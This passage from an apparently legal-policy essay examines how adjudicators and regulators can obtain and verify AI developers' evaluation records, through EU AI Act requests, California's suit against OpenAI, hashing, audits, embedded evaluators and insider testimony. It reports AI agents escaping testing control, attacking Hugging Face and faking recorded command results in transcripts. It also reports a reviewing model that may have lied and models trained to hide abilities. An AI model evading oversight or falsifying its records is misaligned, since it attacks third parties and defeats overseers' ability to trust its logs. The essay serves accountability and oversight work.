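### What the European Commission can demand

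A regulator can ask for records without first bringing a case. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the technical documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to check compliance. For the most capable models, the documentation covers the developer's evaluations and their results. The Commission has to give its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. Article 91 therefore looks well suited to asking when a test ran and on which version of the model.

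Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the information from an Article 91 request isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult the board of member states' representatives. The Commission can ask for access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A new evaluation could show that the model has a dangerous ability, but not whether the developer tested for it before March 3.

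Developers' duties under this part of the Act began on August 2, 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and fine providers began on August 2, 2026.

Whether a company must answer a "simple" request depends on which EU law the Commission is using. In competition cases the Commission can send either a simple request or a formal decision. A company can ignore the simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a false answer. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, has the same two levels. Article 91 of the AI Act has only one kind of request, and the better reading is that a company has to answer it. The article obliges the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. A company might still object that the warning in each request has to mention only the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading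 answers.

The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million, which is more than the hypothetical bond.

The claimant would benefit from this only indirectly. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so they may not cover a model used only by the company's own staff. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, and it has no duty to share its file with a private claimant. The bond could require the developer to send the adjudicator a copy of anything it tells a regulator about the named evaluations. This might make developers more guarded with regulators, so the requirement should probably cover dates and versions but not candid discussion of risks.

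### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena without first filing a lawsuit. If a company doesn't comply, he can ask a court to order it to, and disobeying the order is contempt. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026, and his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to providing information about the incident.

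California sued on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties still to be named. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning it believes them but doesn't claim first-hand knowledge.

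The state also accuses OpenAI of having "thwarted" its investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. It alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

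If that is accurate, the state has a number from the company but very little information about the incidents it counts. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80 are losses of control that the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count might include an agent that briefly reached a website it shouldn't have.

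The state makes two legal claims. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure sandboxes while failing to follow its own internal policies. This is close to an accusation of breaking a safety commitment, although the caption of the complaint doesn't name SB 53, the law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

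The state wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting each misleading statement, or each customer who relied on one, as a violation could produce a far larger total.

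OpenAI disputes this account. Pusateri told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behavior, including detailed technical and independent reports, and said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. In the remarks the AP published, he did not dispute the figure of 80 or describe what the company had handed over.

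In the latest public step, a newsletter of November 22, Bonta repeated his accusation that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, as reported in Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court had ruled on any of the allegations when IBTimes UK described the suit, including the one that OpenAI withheld information.

A thin response can have innocent explanations. Only about seven weeks passed between the announced subpoena and the lawsuit, and negotiating the scope of a broad subpoena can take longer than that. But the state refers to "subpoenas" in the plural, so OpenAI may have had other demands to answer. OpenAI's own published policy also makes the allegation more awkward. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that on September 16 the company announced a framework for disclosing such incidents, under which it would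 err on the side of transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain.

Filing the lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get records, because it can now use ordinary discovery. It can also make specific requests, such as for the internal report on each of the 80 incidents. OpenAI could hardly reply that the state was only guessing that the incidents had happened.

Private groups start with much less access to evidence because they have no subpoena power before they sue. In November, four advocacy organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same Unfair Competition Law. The introduction to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on news reports of incidents, such as AI agents trying to hack a university's digital library and sending a false report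 to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general does not have to do.

Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry and that a coalition of attorneys general from 15 states is also seeking information from OpenAI about the hack. A company that ignores a request made without a subpoena risks only bad publicity and a later subpoena.

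### A test for deciding who gets access

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test that judges could use before trial, when a claimant needs access to make out its case. The test is not law, but it draws on existing ideas such as relevance and proportionality. They start from the observation that one kind of access can often replace another. A claimant who can't get the model itself may be able to make its case with good documentation and enough computing power to run tests, and one who can't get the documents may be able to use the logs.

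First, the judge compares what each side has in the seven categories described earlier, from models and data to expertise and computing power. The request fails if the claimant could prove its case without more access, or couldn't prove it even with everything the developer has. The claimant on the bond has a conference talk and an undated safety report. It can't prove with these that the evaluations came late, but it could with the developer's logs, so its request passes this step.

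A judge deciding whether to order disclosure would do better to ask whether a complete set of records would prove the breach if the accusation were true than whether the developer's existing records would prove it. The judge can't know before disclosure whether the existing records support the claimant. If the developer has deleted its transcripts and logs, the claimant couldn't prove its case even with access to the remaining files, so a judge who asked only about those files would refuse disclosure and the developer would gain from the deletion.

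In the second step, the judge compares two ratios:

benefit of the requested access / risk of the requested access ≥ benefit of the baseline access / risk of the baseline access

A request for a developer's records goes forward if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as the baseline's. The baseline is the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of its claim. Benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access by itself. Risk is what the developer could lose through disclosure, multiplied by the probability of losing it.

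For the bond, the baseline for a claim of late testing is a handful of dates and version numbers. Suppose the claimant would otherwise have to spend $2 million to find these, and releasing them carries a 1% chance of a leak that costs the developer $2 million. The expected loss is $20,000, so the baseline ratio of value to expected loss is 100. Full transcripts might be worth $3 million to the claimant, but a 1% chance of a $100 million leak gives an expected loss of $1 million. Their ratio is 3, which is below the baseline, so the request fails. Transcripts with the model's answers blacked out might be worth $2.5 million and carry the same $20,000 expected loss as the dates. Their ratio is 125, which is above the baseline, so that request passes.

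The result depends heavily on what the claimant alleges. If it accuses the developer of running the named tests so half-heartedly that they hardly counted, it needs the transcripts to prove it. The transcripts then become the baseline, and a request for them passes automatically, so a claimant could get more records by accusing the developer of more. The definition of benefit also fits records poorly. It suits a model or a dataset, which an outsider with enough money could copy, but an outsider cannot recreate a record of what happened on March 3 at any price. The $2 million figure above is therefore somewhat arbitrary.

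The second step makes the problem less circular, because a claimant with a legally recognized claim is entitled to the baseline without first producing evidence from the files. But some people with baseless suspicions will also get it. This does little harm for the bond if they get only a few dates, but more if they get a model's answers to questions about pathogens.

In the third step, the developer can offer a substitute. The judge accepts it only if it would let the claimant prove the same thing and doesn't make the ratio worse. A manager's sworn statement that the tests ran on time wouldn't qualify, since the claimant couldn't check it. A cloud company's record of the test jobs might show when the tests ran but not which model version was tested. A neutral expert's report giving both would probably be acceptable, and it would reveal less of the developer's confidential information than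 the transcripts would.

Cen and colleagues would also let a developer that values confidentiality above all else accept an adverse inference instead of giving access. A developer that stood to lose $500 million would rarely choose this. But if the penalty were a $1 million fine under SB 53, accepting the inference might be a cheap way to keep damaging records secret.

### Objections to disclosure, and ways to meet them

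Confidentiality doesn't override access in this test. Cen and colleagues count it as a risk in the second step and let the developer reduce that risk in the third, because they found that courts tend to reach a standstill when they treat confidentiality as an automatic bar to access. The weight each objection deserves depends on whether a safeguard can address it.

Developers can protect trade secrets with a protective order, which limits who may read the files and what they may do with them. Judges often restrict sensitive material to outside lawyers and experts, so the claimant's own staff never see it. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order that barred a newspaper from publishing what it had obtained in discovery. An order works less well if the only qualified experts also consult for the developer's rivals, since they can't forget what they have read.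 It can also keep useful evidence from the next claimant. The defendant in *Pickett* won access partly because lawyers in an earlier case had obtained another program's code and the findings had become known. The adjudicator could seal the transcripts' contents but publish the dates and its ruling.

User privacy is a serious objection to releasing millions of customers' chats. Removing names doesn't fully protect users, because people often identify themselves in what they type. Privacy is a weak objection to releasing evaluation transcripts. Logs of internal use contain employees' prompts, but the claimant needs only the date of first use and the kind of work involved.

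A model's answers about pathogens or cyberattacks could help someone do harm, and punishing whoever leaked them wouldn't undo the leak. The usual safeguard for very sensitive files is a secure review room. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI over its training data agreed with the company that their lawyers could inspect the data on a secured computer with no internet connection. A claimant who alleges late testing doesn't need the model's answers, so the developer can black them out. If the dispute is over whether the results crossed the danger threshold, someone has to read the answers, and a neutral expert with suitable security clearance is a better choice than the claimant's lawyers. METR and Redwood Research's review after the Hugging Face incident suggests that this is practical, but OpenAI had agreed to that review, and a developer resisting a claim might object to every proposed expert.

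Courts already have ways to control the cost. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case, the plaintiff wanted emails stored on backup tapes that would be expensive to restore. The judge had UBS restore a sample first, to see whether the tapes held anything useful, and later made the plaintiff pay part of the cost of restoring the rest. Sampling can work well on the bond too. If the developer ran 40 named evaluations and 10 were late, checking 10 at random would catch at least one late one about 96% of the time.

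Sampling works less well if the developer says its files are too large to search. In the copyright case *Kadrey v. Meta*, the court limited what the plaintiffs could get because the raw data was "massive compared to the datasets actually used". A developer can't make that objection to a request for a few dozen timestamps, unless poor storage has left it unable to find them.

Legal privilege is harder to get around, because it protects some documents however much the other side needs them. It covers confidential communications with lawyers for the purpose of getting legal advice, but not the underlying facts. An engineer who told a lawyer when a test ran can still be required to say when it ran. A related rule protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, and the bank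 later tried to use this rule to withhold Mandiant's report. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over, finding that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit.

A developer could have its lawyers commission every review of an early release and then claim that the reviews are privileged. The bond can prevent much of this by stating that evaluation records, access logs and approvals of internal use are ordinary business records, whoever receives copies. For other documents, the developer should have to list the date, author and general subject of each one it withholds. If the claimant challenges an entry, the adjudicator would have to read the document to decide whether it can be withheld, and might then find it hard to forget. The International Bar Association's rules allow an arbitrator to appoint an independent expert to read the document and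 report only on whether the objection to producing it is sound.

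## How can an adjudicator tell whether the records are complete and genuine?

Suppose the developer in the invented case hands over its transcripts, dated March 1 and 2, just before staff began using the model. The claimant still has three reasons to doubt them. Someone may have altered the files, such as by changing the dates. The developer may have handed over only its favorable runs. Or the files may be complete and accurate, but the test may have been too weak to find a dangerous ability.

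An adjudicator needs different checks for altered files, missing files and weak tests. An altered file won't match a digital fingerprint that the developer gave to an outsider when it created the file. Comparing the developer's records with records that somebody else kept tends to reveal missing files. To find out whether a test was too weak, an expert usually has to rerun it on the same version of the model.

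### Fingerprints for files

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same string, but changing one digit of a date in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

The developer's software can hash each transcript as soon as a test run ends and send the hash to an outside time-stamping service. The service adds the date and time, digitally signs the result and returns it as a receipt. In a dispute, an expert hashes the transcript the developer has produced and compares the new hash with the one in the receipt. A match shows that the file existed at the time stamped on the receipt and that nobody has changed it since.

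The cryptographers Haber and Stornetta proposed a scheme like this in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). The service itself might backdate a document, so they linked each receipt to earlier ones. The developer can link its own log entries the same way, by including in each one the hash of the entry before it. Removing or inserting an entry then changes every later hash. If the developer deposits the latest hash every evening, it can rewrite undetected only the entries made since the last deposit.

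A hash doesn't reveal a model's answers or a developer's methods, so most objections to disclosure don't apply to depositing one. An outsider could work out a very short entry, such as a date, by hashing every possible date, unless the software adds random characters to the entry before hashing it. American courts already use hashes for a narrower purpose. Since 2017, Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a party authenticate copied files with a certificate from a qualified person, who has usually compared the hashes of the copy and the original.

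A matching hash doesn't show that the original file was true. A developer could write a false transcript on March 2 and deposit its hash that evening, though it would have to plan the lie before anyone complained. AI agents can also falsify a record before anyone hashes it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had faked the recorded result of a command in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed. All the fakes it found were small tests, but the falsified transcripts would still have matched their hashes. In a post that October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical. For the bond, this means the logging software should run where the model can't reach it.

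### Runs that the developer leaves out

A developer can mislead an adjudicator with genuine transcripts by withholding others. Suppose the bond's threshold is 20 tasks solved out of 100, and the model has an independent 24% chance of solving each task. A single run will fall below the threshold about 15% of the time by luck. A developer that runs the test five times and produces only the lowest score has about a 55% chance of showing a result below the threshold. It could still do this after depositing a separate hash for each run, by revealing only the run it preferred.

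The developer should keep one numbered log and enter each run before it starts. If the log lists runs 1 to 5 and the developer produces records only for run 3, it has to explain where the other records are.

A developer could still leave a run out of the log, and only an outsider's record, such as a cloud company's bill or an evaluator's own copy of the transcripts, can reveal that. These outsiders don't stand to lose the $500 million, although a cloud company may not want to upset a large customer. A cloud bill also usually doesn't show which model ran, and a developer that owns its data centers doesn't receive one.

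### Running the test again

To repeat an evaluation, an expert needs the exact version of the model that the developer tested. The developer would have to archive the model's weights and everything else that affected the result, such as the instructions, tools, testing software and time limits. It would also deposit a hash of the weights, so the expert could confirm that the archived model is the one named in the transcripts.

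Storing a model's weights is cheap. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which would cost about $2,400 to keep for five years at two cents per gigabyte per month. Security is a bigger worry, because the weights are what a thief would most want. The developer could keep the archive encrypted on its own systems, but the expert must then have a right to run the model there. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model responsible for most of the attack and closed it to researchers, so METR couldn't query it.

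A model's output is partly random, so an honest rerun will rarely give the same score. Suppose the developer reported 15 out of 100 and one rerun by the expert scores 24. Two honest runs of the same model would differ by at least nine about 13% of the time, so this gap is weak evidence against the developer. If the expert runs the test ten times and averages 24, the model's true rate is probably close to 24%, and a single honest run would score 15 or lower only about 2% of the time. A reported score of 21 would be unremarkable. If the model reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails the rest, its scores will vary less than this, and a smaller gap would be suspicious. The expert can measure that variation from the ten reruns.

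The expert should do this twice, first with the developer's original settings and then with more effort. If the original settings give about 15 again and the extra effort gives 24, the record is probably genuine and the test was weak. If the original settings give 24, the developer's record is in doubt. A weak test is a breach only if the bond sets a minimum effort, such as a number of attempts per task and the tools the model must have.

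Developers can also prepare a model for questions they have already seen. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes ways of testing a model on questions that its developer can't see. In one, according to researchers at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". In another, the AILuminate benchmark, the operators keep spare sets of questions so they can rotate them. An adjudicator's expert could add hidden questions to the rerun, and a much higher score on those would suggest that the developer had trained the model to hide its ability on the known ones.

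A rerun can't date the original test, though, and the claimant in the invented case mainly needs the dates checked.

### Checking the dates on the bond

The developer claims that it ran the named evaluations on March 1 and 2, but it actually began them on March 10 and changed the dates before handing over the transcripts. Suppose there are 40 evaluations with 250 attempts each, making 10,000 transcripts, and the expert finds that the transcripts average about a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), or 10 billion in total. If one chip handles 1,000 tokens a second, the tests took 10 million chip-seconds, or about 2,800 chip-hours.

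Sixteen chips could run the evaluations in about a week, which is how long they usually take. Finishing in the two days the developer claims would have required nearly 60 chips. The adjudicator therefore asks the cloud company how much computing the developer's testing account used. If it used 300 chip-hours on March 1 and 2, and 2,900 in the week from March 10, only about a tenth of the tests could have run before staff began using the model.

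The developer might reply that it ran the tests on other machines, but it would then have to name them, and the adjudicator could ask for their records too. It might also say that the computing in the week of March 10 was for another model, which the bill can't disprove. Time-stamped hashes would help here, because a developer with no receipt dated before March 10 for any of the 10,000 transcripts would need to explain both the missing receipts and the missing computing. A server clock set to the wrong date wouldn't explain either one.

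Without the deposits, the claimant would have to rely on the cloud company's records and the developer's failure to explain them. This would probably be enough to meet the "more likely than not" standard, since a developer that had really hurried its tests should be able to say where it ran them.

### What an auditor could vouch for

These checks work better if someone independent was already examining the records before the dispute. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors verify developers' safety claims using confidential information, including staff interviews and records of how the company allocates its computing power. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

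At level 1, described as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. In the invented case, the auditor could report how the version it received performed, but not whether staff had already been using that version. A level 2 auditor sees more confidential material, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. It could compare the test dates with the access logs and ask staff when they started using the version. This would expose a late test unless someone had falsified the logs.

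At level 3, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions and examines the full range of relevant systems and procedures, so it would have a better chance of finding a run that the developer had deliberately left out of its records. The auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at level 4.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say the two highest levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. An adjudicator therefore could not currently rely on an auditor to rule out deception by a determined developer. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, so a certificate for the March 1 model may be weak evidence about the one staff used on March 9.

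### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much an outsider can check in practice. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had acknowledged in July that a full investigation, including of whether particular training runs had caused the behavior, could take weeks or months.

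The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems. They asked for data, and OpenAI decided what to supply. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen and, from its own larger check, estimated that METR had seen roughly 30% of the activity.

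METR planned to publish with that limitation stated, but OpenAI collected a fuller set and invited the team back. With about 1,300 transcripts, METR traced 93 of 100 messages to a specific action and believed it had found the agent behind six more. Because many transcripts had gaps, it concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR learned only from the extra files that agents had succeeded in faking parts of their transcripts, which changed its findings.

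The same test would work on the bond. An expert could pick 100 random requests from the log of the server that runs the model and look for the matching evaluation transcripts or staff sessions. But both of METR's datasets came from OpenAI, so its test was better at catching an incomplete search than deliberate trimming of both sets to match. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system holding the message board before OpenAI copied it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the messages in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

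OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. But the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. METR estimated the time of each action from moments when an agent happened to check a clock, and tested this method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. An approximate start time would be enough to distinguish March 2 from March 10, but not to show whether a test began an hour before or after the first employee logged in.

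Three people couldn't have read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. METR reported that the model made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and might have lied without anyone noticing. A developer's lawyer would challenge METR on this. An adjudicator should give most weight to findings that investigators checked by hand or that don't depend on a model's judgment.

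Even this limited access let METR fill a gap in OpenAI's own report by describing the agents' instructions, which clearly restricted each agent to one specified vulnerability.

### Evaluators who stay inside

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Such an evaluator might have seen on March 3 that staff were using an untested model, instead of having to reconstruct that fact later.

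In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team, and that METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

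Anthropic compared the arrangement to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six people might well miss one early use of a model, so if they report none, an adjudicator shouldn't treat that as proof that none occurred.

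OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as model versions, source code and monitoring systems. A post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces many of the terms. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by reward. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

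Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. That is the question in a claim on the bond, so these assessors would be useful witnesses only if they found a breach while looking for something else. Transluce's work is the most relevant to the doubt about weak tests, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the invented bond is mostly about internal use. Goodfire's independence might also come up. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

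### Redactions and refused attestations

An adjudicator can use a report with gaps if the assessor is free to say how much the gaps matter. Companies have agreed to quite different terms about what assessors may say.

| Arrangement | What the company can remove | What the assessor can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Whether OpenAI removed anything important to the conclusions |
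| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | Sensitive information, from a public report that is only a broad summary | Nothing about the redactions on its own authority |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | What kind of information Anthropic removed, and whether the removal was justified |
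| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavorable | How the removals affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused an attestation |

Disclosure terms have improved since METR's early work with developers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its pilots on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. The terms were worse for a test of OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, though they expected more transparency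 in future. Someone reading only the public summary can't tell whether an important finding is missing.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also bars it from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor working under similar terms that the team started using the model on March 3, and the developer refuses to attest to this. The assessor can report the refusal and explain how it limits the assessment's conclusions. That would help a claimant decide what to request, and an adjudicator might draw an adverse inference if the developer gave no reason for refusing.

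Companies impose these limits partly because they fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic excludes model architectures because it considers them especially likely to leak. In The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI said that its vice president of research and safety had wanted to ensure that outside groups couldn't view its intellectual property. The risk is real. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A company can also argue that an engineer's casual remark may be wrong, and that it should be able to check the remark before anyone publishes it.

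OpenAI says that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't pre-approved and can use a set process to get statements about things they learn informally.

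Critics reply that Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed also called the terms a retreat. A reader commenting on the web version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted access similar to that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested making it compulsory after serious incidents.

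For a claim on the bond, the critics have the better argument about staff and messages. The companies have a sound case for protecting architectures, and doing so does almost no harm to the claim, because the claimant can still use dates, version numbers and approvals, which don't reveal how a model works inside. The Slack messages matter more, because staff probably discussed there whether they could start before the tests finished.

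Fear of losing access can also influence what an assessor writes. METR acknowledged in its report that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. An adjudicator could reasonably assume that an assessor in this position will understate criticism more often than exaggerate it.

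### Could the assessor testify?

The terms that companies and assessors have announced cover publication but not whether an assessor could give evidence against the company. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident in September 2026, but a claimant would need a witness who could answer questions about confidential files.

In an American court, a private confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse a witness from answering a subpoena, though the judge can restrict who hears the testimony. Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge excuse an outside expert from disclosing opinions that come from a study neither side requested and don't describe the specific events in dispute. This protection probably wouldn't cover an assessor who saw the developer run its tests late, because the assessor would be describing those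 events and may have been working at the developer's request. An arbitrator has less power to make outsiders testify, and an assessor who depends on the developer's goodwill may not volunteer.

The bond can deal with this by requiring the developer's contract with each assessor to let the assessor testify to the adjudicator in a closed hearing, including about anything the developer removed from the public report. The developer should also have to keep the full version of each report. The public has seen a broad summary of a 61-page report that OpenAI received on its monitoring system. METR's private report on the Hugging Face incident had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. A claimant who knew such a report existed could ask for it by name.

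## What is an insider's evidence worth, and can insiders safely give it?

A claimant can ask for a report by name only if it knows the report exists, and often only someone inside the developer can supply the name. An insider can also testify about what happened or hand over copies of records. These three kinds of help need different checks and carry different risks for the insider.

### Testimony and leaked documents

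Suppose an engineer at the developer testifies that colleagues started using the model on March 3, before the evaluations ran. Her evidence is worth much more if she used the model herself than if she heard about it from someone else. American federal courts generally require witnesses to have personal knowledge and exclude most second-hand statements. But a claimant can use what an employee said about her own work while the company employed her, even if she never testifies. The conference talk in the invented case qualifies. An interview she gives after leaving the company would not, so the claimant would have to call her as a witness.

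The adjudicator should press the insider for details it can check, such as the task, the time of day and who else was logged in. The developer may reply that she has a grudge. That is a good reason to check her account, but it doesn't make the access logs less reliable.

The number of witnesses matters less than whether they are independent. Suppose insiders allege early use at half of the developers in breach and at 5% of the compliant ones. If one developer in five is in breach, one insider's allegation raises the chance of breach from 20% to about 71%. A second insider who saw the early use separately would raise it to about 96%. A colleague who only repeats what the first insider told him would not raise it at all, so the adjudicator should ask each witness how they know.

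Documents written before the dispute are usually better evidence than memories. But a screenshot is easy to fake, and an engineer who copies part of a chat may leave out the reply that explains the rest. The simplest check is to make the developer produce its own copy. If the developer deposited a hash of the file, an expert can check either copy against that hash.

The engineer has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. American courts don't generally exclude evidence from a civil case just because a private person broke such an agreement to get it. But a judge can order the documents returned or penalize lawyers who encouraged the copying, and privileged documents stay privileged. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), where an employee had given confidential company files to her lawyers, the appeals court considered how she got them, what they contained, whom she gave them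 to and why, the employer's privacy policy, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without violating that policy. An engineer who copied one job log that she used every day would do better under these factors than one who downloaded the whole evaluation folder. In arbitration, the International Bar Association's rules allow but don't require a tribunal to exclude illegally obtained evidence.

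European law gives more protection to people who report breaches of EU law. Under the Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, 2019), they aren't liable for acquiring the information unless doing so was a crime in itself. They can also disclose trade secrets if they reasonably believe this is necessary to reveal the breach.

### Pointing to the right records

The engineer can avoid most of these problems by telling the adjudicator where to look instead of handing anything over. Suppose the claimant asks for all test records on the "final model" from early March, and the developer replies that it found none under that name. The engineer can then explain that staff call the model Juniper, that its evaluations ran in a job queue called bio-eval-4, and that a manager approved early use in a chat thread on March 3.

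The adjudicator orders the developer to produce the queue's start times and the thread. The start times show that the evaluations began on March 10, and the thread shows that staff already had the model. The claimant can prove the breach from the developer's own records, so nobody has to decide whether the engineer is honest, and she doesn't have to testify. If she were lying or mistaken, the start times would show that the tests ran on March 1 and 2, and the developer would have lost an afternoon's work producing the records.

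An insider's pointer also makes an order easier to get, because the request is narrow, and spares the claimant most of the searching. If it cuts the claimant's cost from $2 million to $200,000 and the developer's stays at $100,000, then under Hay and Spier's formula the developer bears the burden of production only when the chance of breach is above a third, up from about 5%. An insider therefore weakens the case for shifting the burden, though a claimant can't count on finding one.

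If the developer denies that the thread exists, another participant or a backup could disprove that specific claim, and the adjudicator could then draw a strong adverse inference.

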